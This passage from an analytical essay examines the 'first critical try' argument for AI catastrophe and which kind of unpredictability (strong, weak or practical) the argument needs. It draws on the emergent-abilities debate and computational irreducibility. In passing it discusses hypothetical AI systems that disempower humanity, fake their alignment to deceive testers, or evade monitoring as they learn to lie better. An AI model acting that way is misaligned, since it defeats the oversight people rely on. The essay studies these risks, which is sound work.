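# Which kind of unpredictability the "first critical try" argument for AI risk needs

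## The argument and the place where unpredictability enters it

The "first critical try" argument is one of the main arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe. Its proponents hold that the first AI system able to disempower humanity must behave safely the first time, because nobody would be able to correct a failure and try again. Engineers usually find out why an early version failed and then build a better one, but proponents argue that this method would stop working just when AI becomes most dangerous.

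The best-known version of the argument is in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect such a system to kill everyone. Yudkowsky returned to the argument most recently in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which opens with a space probe that no technician could reach once it had landed on Mars.

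Almost everyone who discusses the argument agrees that it needs some claim about prediction, because having only one try would matter much less if developers could work out beforehand how the dangerous system would behave. People disagree about what the claim is. Some take it to be that the behaviour of a complex system can't be worked out from its parts. Others take it to be that people will have managed to test little before the first critical try.

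### Four items from Yudkowsky's list

The core of the argument is in item 3. Yudkowsky describes a "dangerous" level of intelligence by example. One such system could design molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. Another could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He grants that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose failures they survive, but past the dangerous level, a bad enough error leaves nobody to learn from it. He thinks that if humanity could go back four years after every disaster and try again, people would find out within a century which ideas work. He denies that anything on his list is impossible in principle, and attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries.

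Item 10 applies this to AI training. Developers train a system by running it, scoring what it does and adjusting it to score better. To train a system directly not to kill its operators, they would have to run one that might kill its operators and give it a low score if it did. They can't do that, so they train under safe conditions and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers call the difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later a distributional shift.

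Yudkowsky argues in item 12 that this gap is wide because a much more intelligent system has options, both in the world and in its own reasoning, that a less intelligent one lacks. A problem may never appear at the lower level, or it may appear there, go away after a first patch, and come back later.

Item 13 adds problems that don't naturally arise until systems are already dangerous. One example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is, where "aligned" means having the aims its developers intended. Yudkowsky assumes we know nothing about when this problem appears relative to the others, and so guesses that it falls in the middle. On that guess, about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligent system will first appear after systems have begun to deceive the people testing them. That share rests on the guess rather than on a measurement, and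 it would be much smaller if deception appeared near the end. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could provoke late problems early, in a laboratory. For that to help, they would have to foresee the problems and reproduce them in the right form, and their fixes would also have to work outside the laboratory.

Item 3 gives a reason to think that a mistake would be final, while items 10, 12 and 13 give reasons to expect a mistake. Those three all concern how far evidence from safe systems generalizes. Someone who accepted item 3 in full but rejected the other three would have little reason to worry.

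### What makes a try critical

"A dangerous level of intelligence" is hard to define, so Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, uses power instead. He defines the first critical try as the first point at which AI has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, which means roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four types of advantage. In a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over alone. In a coordination advantage, a set of agents could take over together and are able to coordinate. The other two are short-term and long-term correlation advantages, where humanity would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short or a long period, even without coordinating.

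The definition's main merit is that it concerns what AI systems could do and leaves open what they would choose to do. As long as no AI could take over, people are safe whatever the systems want. Once some AI could, safety depends on how it makes choices, so developers need to know something about its motives that they could previously get wrong without endangering people.

The definition needs three qualifications. There may be no sharp threshold, since a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, which may rise somewhat with each new system. Developers may not know that the critical try is under way. And getting the first one right doesn't end the risk, because a more powerful system may follow.

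Carlsmith also shows that a critical try isn't necessarily alarming, because an irreversible mistake is alarming only to the extent that someone might make it. A man who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison. If he is wrong, he won't learn from it, but drinking is still reasonable because the assumption is extremely likely to be true. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano could in theory set off an eruption that kills everyone, but the experimenter may reasonably go ahead if the evidence strongly suggests that it won't.

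### The argument in five premises

The following reconstruction of the argument separates several claims that Yudkowsky and others tend to state together. No author in the debate sets the argument out in quite this form.

1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to disempower humanity if it acts to do so.
2. If it does so, nobody can correct the failure afterwards.
3. Nobody can reproduce those conditions beforehand at stakes that people would survive.
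4. What people learn under safer conditions does not suffice to predict behaviour under the critical ones with the confidence the stakes call for.
5. Without adequate prediction, failure at that point is likely enough to matter.

From these it follows that the first critical try carries a serious risk of a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

Premise 1 is a forecast, and people can work to make it false. Carlsmith thinks it far from obvious that any single AI will ever be able to take over, and he wants developers and governments to make sure that none can. Premise 1 also includes groups of AIs because he is less hopeful about preventing them from gaining this ability. The natural way to control one very capable agent is to have other capable agents watch it, and together those agents might be able to take over even if none could alone.

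Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since a failure that humanity could correct would not count as disempowerment in the relevant sense. It does allow for lesser failures that people survive and study. For example, a developer might catch an AI attempting a takeover that had no chance of success, and could learn a lot from it.

Premise 3 reflects something close to a dilemma, not just a practical difficulty. If a test gives an AI a real chance to overpower humanity, it isn't safe. If the chance is fake, the test differs from the real situation in a way that may matter. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, emphasizes the second possibility. An AI that falls for a fake weapon is less capable than one that would see through it, and being told that one has a weapon is different from having built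 it and understood it in detail. So a method that keeps the fooled AI from misbehaving has passed a test only when the AI can't overpower humanity ("Before"), while people need it to work when the AI can ("After").

Premise 3 rules out a full rehearsal, and premise 4 adds that no substitute is good enough. Carlsmith treats premise 4 as separable from the others. It doesn't follow from premise 3, because people can often predict an event well even when they can't rehearse it. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which succeeded because engineers had learned enough from less risky situations that were similar in the right ways. Premise 4 is the prediction premise, and the only place where unpredictability enters the argument.

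Premise 5 often goes unstated. The supervolcano case shows that getting from "we can't tell whether this will go well" to "this will probably go badly" requires a separate argument.

### Strong emergence, weak emergence and practical unpredictability

Much of the dispute about premise 4 is framed in terms of emergence, a word with many meanings. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, counts a property as emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. For example, a lump of gold is shiny although its individual atoms are not. Emergence in this broad sense has no special connection to surprise. McKenzie lists unpredictability among the features that people have associated with emergence, but notes that nobody has shown it to be necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty. Calling an AI's dangerous behaviour "emergent" in this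 sense therefore tells us almost nothing about whether anyone could predict it, so we need narrower notions to address that question.

**Strong emergence** is the most demanding kind. In *Strong and weak emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2006) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when it arises from a lower level but truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the idea to C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that the characteristic properties of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of their parts, taken alone or in wholes of a different form.

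In the familiar example, a colour-blind scientist knows every physical fact about the brain but, Chalmers thinks, still cannot deduce what it is like to see red. In the earlier *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he calls consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence and doubts that there are others. He also separates emergent qualities, such as the look of red, from emergent behaviour, where the low-level laws would not determine even how the parts move. Emergent behaviour is the kind that would matter here, because an AI would have to act to disempower humanity. Chalmers sees no compelling evidence for it, though he leaves open that some interpretations of quantum mechanics involve it.

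**Weak emergence** is a notion from the study of complex systems. The definition that matters for prediction comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule that governs the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation. The property follows from these without anything mysterious, but there is no shortcut for deriving it, so one has to apply the rule step by step and see what happens.

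Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. A more everyday example is a traffic jam that forms on a busy road without an accident. Each driver only speeds up and brakes in response to the car in front, but predicting where and when a particular jam will form would require following the cars through their interactions.

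Bedau says this has nothing to do with human limits, since even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate, though it would be much faster than we are. He also says that weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle, because anyone who has the rule and all the relevant conditions can run the system and see what happens. He admits that we usually lack proof that no shortcut exists, and that the evidence is people's failure to find one when they have looked.

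(Chalmers uses "weak emergence" differently, for high-level facts that are *unexpected* given the low-level rules. What is unexpected depends on who is doing the expecting. Bedau's condition doesn't, and a writer who slides between the two can make an ordinary surprise look like a limit on all possible prediction.)

**Practical unpredictability** is failure to predict something with the knowledge, tests, time and money available, whether or not prediction is possible in principle. For example, whether a used car's gearbox fails in the first month may depend on wear already in the metal. A workshop could find that wear by taking the gearbox apart, given a week, but the buyer has only a twenty-minute test drive. The drive is also less informative because it takes place in town, while the breakdown will happen on a motorway in winter. The fault need not be emergent to be unpredictable in this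 sense.

### Three readings of premise 4

Each notion gives a different account of why evidence from safe conditions falls short.

- *The strong-emergence reading.* Nobody could deduce how the system will behave under critical conditions, however complete their knowledge of its parts and however good their reasoning.
- *The weak-emergence reading.* The behaviour follows from how the system works, but the only way to find out is to run it under critical conditions, and if that run goes wrong it is the catastrophe itself.
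- *The practical reading.* The people in charge will not be able to predict the behaviour well enough with what they have, for whatever reason.

The practical reading is the least demanding. If either of the other two is correct, the people in charge can't predict the behaviour well enough in practice. The reverse doesn't hold, as the car buyer example shows. A lack of time, a poor theory or a system that conceals its aims could each make the practical reading true, even without emergence.

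Both emergence readings also depend on premise 3 more than they might seem to. On Bedau's reading, one generally has to run the Game of Life to discover whether a random starting position will soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. But somebody who watches enough random starts can measure how often gliders appear and state a reliable probability for the next start. Strong emergence also allows prediction from past observations. On Chalmers's view, states of consciousness go with states of the brain in a lawful way, so a person who had learned the law could use it to predict, even though they could never have deduced the law from physics. Broad's wording leaves room for this too, since it rules out deduction from wholes of a *different* form. In all these cases, emergence blocks prediction only if there are too few earlier observations of the right kind, and whether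 that will be true for AI depends on what developers can safely observe.

A further claim, that AI abilities jump suddenly with a small increase in a model's size, often gets mixed up with these three. It concerns the rate of change, and Yudkowsky lists fast gains as a separate item (number 15). One commenter in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even if progress from Before to After is continuous, people still have to generalise from failures they can observe to a situation in which failure kills the observer. A jump would leave less time to prepare, which makes premise 4 easier to believe, but the premise could be true without one.

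### How to tell which reading the argument needs

We can test how much unpredictability the argument requires by replacing a stronger reading of premise 4 with a weaker one and leaving the other four premises unchanged. If the conclusion still follows, the argument does not require the stronger reading.

Suppose an inspector tells a driver not to take a forty-tonne lorry over an old bridge because the bridge can't carry any weight. A passer-by points out that people cycle across it every day, so the inspector's reason is false. But the advice still follows from the weaker claim that the bridge can't carry forty tonnes. To show that the lorry can cross safely, the passer-by would have to refute that claim too.

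Premise 4 can also be weakened too far. If it meant only that nobody can be *certain* how the system will behave, it would be true but useless to the argument, because nobody can be certain how a bottle of water will behave either. The premise therefore refers to the confidence the stakes call for. Some practical unpredictability is too slight to support the conclusion, so anyone who relies on the practical reading has to show that enough uncertainty remains after testing. Replacing premise 4 with a weaker version must also leave the other premises unchanged. If the conclusion then follows only because someone has strengthened premise 5, the burden of proof has shifted to that premise.

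The test helps separate three questions that critics and defenders of the argument often confuse. A reading is *required* if the conclusion no longer follows when a weaker reading replaces it. It is *sufficient* if it yields the conclusion when combined with the other premises. Whether it is *true* depends on what AI systems and their developers are like, not on how the argument is arranged. Strong emergence might be true of consciousness and still play no part in this argument. The practical reading might be sufficient but false, for example if developers become very good at testing. Refuting a required reading would defeat the argument but wouldn't show that AI is safe, since there may be other reasons to worry.

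## Critics who say the danger rests on emergence that AI does not show

Some researchers think that fears of an AI catastrophe depend on a belief in emergence, and that existing AI systems don't support that belief. Their strongest argument is that a neural network is an ordinary computation, so all of its output can in principle be deduced. They add that the sudden leaps in ability that alarmed people in 2022 may reflect how researchers scored their tests more than how the systems changed.

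Nearly all of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a digit) in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, to improve its predictions.

### Why strong emergence does not fit a neural network

A neural network's parts are simple, and developers have a complete record of them. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. Language models usually pick at random among the likely next tokens, but the random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. So anyone who has the weights, the input and the seed could calculate the output. Doing this by hand for a large model would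 take one person far longer than a lifetime, but strong emergence concerns what people could deduce in principle.

Havlík (2025), a philosopher, defends the emergence of AI abilities in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* ("LLM" is short for large language model), but he accepts this much. He treats a trained network with fixed weights as deterministic and attributes its apparent randomness to the chance that developers deliberately add to vary a model's text and to tiny rounding differences in computer hardware. Networks can be extremely sensitive to such differences. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as drawing all the starting weights afresh. Reproducing a training run exactly would therefore require knowing how the hardware rounds, but that rounding is itself part of the deterministic computation.

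Chalmers's one clear candidate for strong emergence is consciousness. Even if an AI were conscious and nobody could deduce its experience from its weights, people could still deduce every command, message and line of code it sent out.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says in a footnote to an explainer on emergence that definitions on which the whole is impossible to predict from its parts "certainly do not apply to deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks. That seems right, and it rules out the strong-emergence reading of premise 4. But it doesn't let anyone predict what an AI will do, because deducing the output requires the input, and the input to an AI at large in the world depends on what people, markets and other computers do next.

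### The evidence for sudden jumps

Most of the published dispute concerns sudden jumps instead. It goes back to Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which received more than 5,500 citations in about four years, according to McKenzie. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extending the trend from the smaller models. This was surprising because models' average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, over more than seven orders of magnitude, as developers enlarge the models and use more computation to train them.

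Arithmetic is the standard example. Researchers gave models a few solved problems followed by a new one, a method called few-shot prompting. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score for Google's LaMDA rose sharply at 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

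Wei and colleagues also describe a case where experts drew the wrong lesson from a flat trend. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of a different design. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the proposed changes.

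Some training methods help large models and harm small ones. When researchers trained models to follow written instructions, models with eight billion parameters or fewer got worse at new tasks, while a model with 68 billion got better. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models would have dropped it. (Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the threshold was not a fixed property of the ability.)

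Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their paper, warning that a score which counts only perfect answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six of the tasks, they found that small models were already giving the right answer more probability while their test scores were still near chance. But they thought this could not predict the scale at which the jump would come or explain why jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get perfectly right.

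### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed that warning into a full alternative explanation. They argued that the scoring rule can make test scores jump even when a model family is improving smoothly.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the test gives a point only for a perfect answer, the expected score is $p^{10}$. If the test counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number of errors is $10(1-p)$.

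| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but raises the all-or-nothing score by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer errors but raises the score by almost 80 points. Someone who looked only at the all-or-nothing score would say the ability arrived suddenly near the end.

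Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size by assuming that the error per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The probability of a correct token is then $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. If errors are independent, the probability of ten correct tokens is $p^{10}$, which rises steeply as $p$ rises smoothly. They admit that real errors are not independent, but the resulting curves have the same general shape as the published ones.

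Small tests make the effect worse. A model with $p = 0.50$ gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries, so it has roughly a four-in-five chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test and appearing unable to do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, which answers Wei and colleagues' second point. These tests usually give one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from zero to full marks. Its Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

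Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They first gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance under the original scoring.

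They then examined published results from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two rules: the multiple-choice rule above and exact match with the target text. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

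Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the pictures reconstructed to within a fixed error cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared.

This is good evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring, but weaker evidence that all of them did. OpenAI gave the public access to only four sizes of GPT-3, so the smooth curve for GPT-3 rests on four points, and several of the models with claimed jumps were private. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in large language models, and they accept that some abilities might arrive abruptly while others only appear to.

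### The dispute since 2023

The models in these papers are several generations old, and researchers have kept arguing about the jumps. Several replied to Schaeffer and colleagues in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Wei said that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer's group hadn't explained how to predict which scores would rise abruptly, or when. Alex Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic, thought some jumps remain even with continuous scores.

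Later work partly supported Tamkin. Du and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Havlík discusses, plotted ability against a model's error in predicting its training text instead of against its size. On certain tasks the models stayed at chance until that error fell below a threshold, and the turning point remained when they used continuous scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer example, the retrieval problem, which a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model with too few layers can't solve it, so changing the score won't reveal a partial ability. But someone who knows the minimum can predict when the ability becomes possible, even if it appears suddenly.

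*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of around a hundred papers, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps in ability but not others. Some of the remaining jumps appear when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random seeds. The results can fall into two clusters even though the average across runs changes gradually. A smooth average would then be a poor guide to the one system that developers deploy on a first critical try. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

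So the critics have not won this argument, though some people thought they had. CSET reports that the House Science Committee considered the claims of Wei and colleagues "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But CSET points out that researchers found the smooth scores only after they had seen the jumps. Finding the right score beforehand is harder, especially for complicated tasks. CSET's example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. It isn't obvious what anyone could measure in a smaller model to predict when such help would start to make a difference.

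### From test scores to reassurance about catastrophe

Other people, and sometimes the researchers themselves, used these findings to argue that worries about catastrophe are misplaced. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, presents Schaeffer's results as a reason not to fear that developers will create artificial general intelligence by accident. Schaeffer told the institute that such a system might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". These conclusions go well beyond Schaeffer's paper, which doesn't cover whether developers can foresee general intelligence or how such a system would behave.

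Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, draws a similar conclusion about deception in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, written a year after Schaeffer's paper. He compares the all-or-nothing score to a combination lock, where getting nearly all the digits right looks like getting nowhere. Ng thinks AI will learn to deceive gradually, as children do, so people will see it coming from far off. In a game of hide-and-seek, his five-year-old daughter got her three-year-old brother to lie about her hiding place, but Ng overheard her whispered instructions and the boy overacted. If developers keep probing and monitoring their systems, he is confident that they will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

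The third case is skills that models acquire without being trained for them. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2024) attributes supposedly emergent skills to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). Lu and colleagues think a model that follows instructions without examples is probably using the same capacity less visibly. If so, a model that answers questions about social situations is following instructions well and hasn't developed an independent ability to reason about people.

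The University of Bath's press statement on this research, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), goes much further. It calls language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and says that larger ones are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, is more careful in the same statement. She says the evidence doesn't support the emergence of the complex thinking skills people associate with particular threats, but that this doesn't mean AI is no threat at all. Her co-author Tayyar Madabushi repeats the stronger conclusion in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025). He allows that a completely different technology might one day be dangerous, but sees no sign that this is likely.

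The forecast about reasoning has not held up well. By 2025, Berti and colleagues had a section on "large reasoning models", which carry out tasks with many steps. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This doesn't refute Lu and colleagues' explanation of the older models, because developers trained the newer ones to reason. But that explanation offers little reassurance about safety, because a system that can plan a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether it was trained to plan or gained the skill without training.

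### Disputes about the word itself

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, unlike Schaeffer and Lu, object to how the AI literature uses "emergence". They distinguish three claims made under that name: that abilities improve sharply with scale, that models have abilities nobody trained them for, and that models form internal "world models" from predicting text. They find the evidence for each incomplete. More fundamentally, they think that neither suddenness nor surprise makes something emergent. If a program starts working only when its last piece is in place, its performance jumps, but they don't consider that jump emergent.

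For emergence, these critics require a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts what it does. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because a few large-scale quantities, such as load and stiffness, are enough. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would likewise have to find a few internal variables that explain its behaviour without tracking every weight. One candidate is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal picture of the board, but a later study suggested that this picture might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

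*What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) takes a similar view from physics, where temperature summarises the motion of many particles. Rizi is more willing to apply the word "emergence" to language models, and compares the way they acquire arithmetic at sufficient scale to the way temperature becomes meaningful in a large enough system. He adds that what people call emergent usually depends on the limits of their knowledge and tools.

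In this sense of the word, emergence makes a system easier to predict. If Krakauer and colleagues are right that researchers have not shown it in language models, developers may have only billions of weights to work from and no simple theory of how their systems behave. That would make the systems' behavior harder to forecast. Krakauer and colleagues don't discuss catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to count their paper as an argument against the risk of one.

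Havlík argues, by contrast, that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the full sense. He considers the dispute over scores irrelevant, since choosing another score doesn't change what a model can do. For him, emergence is the way huge numbers of simple neurons produce abilities that no single neuron has. He also rejects Lu's explanation, because a prompt reaches the network as a pattern of numbers, and nothing at that level marks some of the numbers as helpful examples and others as the task. He concludes that whatever the network does with them is an ability of the whole network.

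His position on prediction is less clear. He compares networks to Bedau's weakly emergent systems, but he also writes that nobody can deduce a model's general abilities from a detailed description of each neuron's activity, "in principle and even more so in practice". If "each neuron" means each neuron alone, this is true and compatible with everything above. If it means all the neurons and connections together, it conflicts with his own statement that the trained network is deterministic.

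### What follows if the critics are right

The weakest version of premise 4 can be true even if all of these denials are correct, because a system can be fully deterministic, improve smoothly and still fail irreversibly the first time it meets conditions nobody tested.

A 1990s payroll program might store the year as two digits and delete any entry dated later than today, because such entries are usually typing mistakes. Each release is slightly faster and more accurate than the last. On 1 January 2000 the current year becomes "00", so every entry from 1999 seems to be in the future and the program deletes them all. The firm has no backup. This failure is not emergent, and any programmer could have deduced it from the code. The firm lost its records because nobody read the relevant line or set the clock forward on a spare machine. If premise 3 is correct, developers of a dangerous AI would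 be worse off, because they would have no equivalent of the spare machine.

The table shows what premise 4 could still rest on if each critic is right.

| Source | Claim denied | What could still make prediction fail |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Strong emergence in deep learning | Lack of time, knowledge or suitable tests |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Many of the reported sudden jumps | Steady gains that nobody measured with the right score |
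| Ng | Sudden arrival of abilities, including deception | Monitoring that misses a gradual change |
| Lu and colleagues | Skills without training or instruction | Trained skills that a system uses in unforeseen ways |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Loose uses of the word "emergence" | The lack of a simple theory of how the system behaves |

Also, nearly all the tests in this dispute measure what a model *can* do, such as add numbers or answer questions, whereas premise 4 concerns what a system *will* do once it is able to disempower humanity. Even if we could forecast perfectly that next year's model will be able to write a convincing lie, we could not infer from that when it would choose to write one.

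Lu and Tayyar Madabushi come closest to bridging this gap, because they argue that models need explicit instructions for complex tasks and so lack the autonomy to pursue their own plans. If that were true of all future systems, it would cast doubt on premise 1, the forecast that some AI will be able to disempower humanity. But it wouldn't show that people could predict the behaviour of a system that did become capable enough.

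### Whether the critics have a fair target

Some of the people warning about AI did link emergence to danger. Stanford HAI quotes a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, that called for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments and warned of "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Tayyar Madabushi also connects fears about emergent abilities with the call for a pause. Schaeffer and colleagues cite safety researchers who worried that larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. Evidence that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from how the models were scored is a fair reply to people who gave those jumps as their reason for alarm.

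But the letter is a call for a pause, and its phrase leaves unclear which kind of unpredictability the signatories meant. A "black box" is a system whose inner workings people can't interpret, which would be a problem even if its abilities grew in a straight line. Wei and colleagues had already separated the two issues. They discussed risks that might appear only in future models, such as inadvertent deception, and added that risks that grow with scale deserve attention whether or not they meet the definition of emergence.

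None of these critics discusses the first-critical-try argument by name or says that it relies on strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. CSET mentions strong emergence only to set it aside. Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known proponent, does not use strong emergence in his version, so showing that AI lacks it would not refute that version.

### Where gradual progress would help

Smooth progress would still help developers prepare. If they could find the right quantity to measure and extend its curve, they would have some idea of when AI will become able to take over, and could stop short of that point or get ready for it. There would then be less reason for Carlsmith's worry that they may not know a critical try is under way. Recent attempts to forecast larger models' abilities from smaller ones are partly meant to provide such a warning.

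How much warning smooth progress gives depends on which quantity developers measure. Suppose a takeover requires ten separate steps, and a single failed step ends the attempt. By the same arithmetic as before, an AI that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in 90%. Developers who track the reliability of each step would see steady progress, while those who look only for successful attempts in simulation would see very little until quite late. But to track each step, developers would have to know what the steps are, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the AI's plan.

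Ng's argument is the most relevant to premise 4, because its main point doesn't depend on emergence. He thinks that developers who keep testing will notice dangerous behaviour while it is still harmless. This directly contradicts the practical reading, and he could be right even if abilities sometimes jump. His example of deception raises a problem for this view, though. Parents catch a three-year-old because he lies badly. As a liar improves, people catch a smaller and less typical share of his lies, and a tester who has caught none for a while can't easily tell whether the lying has stopped or become good. Gradual improvement gives developers an early period in which to catch and study deception, but Ng's conclusion follows only if they learn enough in that period to recognise or prevent the more skilful kind.

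## The view that prediction is limited in principle: weak emergence and computability

Ng expects developers who keep testing to notice trouble in time. Some computer scientists and philosophers think that prediction has limits that better tests and more money would not remove. Such limits would be compatible with everything the critics of emergence have established. A neural network could be a deterministic computation whose abilities grow smoothly, and running it might still be the only way to find out what it will do.

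*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy 2019) quotes a statement of this view by Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who hold that nobody can verify that a piece of code will always behave as desired without running it and observing what it does. On the first critical try, people would therefore learn how the system behaves under critical conditions only when it is too late to use the knowledge. Premise 4 would then be true of every developer, however careful. This appeals to defenders of the argument, who would not have to show that AI companies will be rushed or careless.

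### What "only by simulation" means

We can predict some systems without working through every step. A formula gives the balance of a savings account with fixed interest, and calculating the balance after a thousand years takes no more effort than after ten. Bedau's weakly emergent properties have no such shortcut, so the work of predicting them grows with how far ahead one wants to predict.

This can happen even when the rule is very simple, as in the Game of Life. Suppose the grid is empty except for one unbroken row of live cells.

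| Length of the row | What it turns into | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | A bar that flips between horizontal and vertical forever | None |
| 4 cells | A ring of six cells that never changes | 2 |
| 5 cells | Four separate flipping bars | 6 |
| 6 cells | Nothing: every cell dies | 12 |

Anyone can check these results on squared paper. The rows differ by a single cell, but it is hard to see how we could predict from its length that the row of six dies out. The natural way to find out what a longer row does is to run it.

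Some facts about the Game of Life can be worked out without running it. Bedau points out that a little thought is enough to show that a grid of dead cells, or one with a few stable patterns far apart, will never produce a glider. Weak emergence therefore depends on the particular property and starting position, and one system can have many properties that can be predicted only by running it alongside many that can be worked out in advance.

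Some patterns in the Game of Life fire gliders at regular intervals, and others destroy any glider that hits them. John Conway, who invented the game, proved that players can arrange these patterns into the logic circuits of a computer able to run any program. So no procedure can determine, for every possible starting position, whether the grid will ever settle down.

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

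The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a similar idea computational irreducibility. In the interview *How will AI Affect Education, the Arts & Society?*, he explains that someone who knows a system's rules may still have to follow a billion steps of its operation to find out what it does. He thinks this frustrates mathematical science's old hope of finding a formula for everything.

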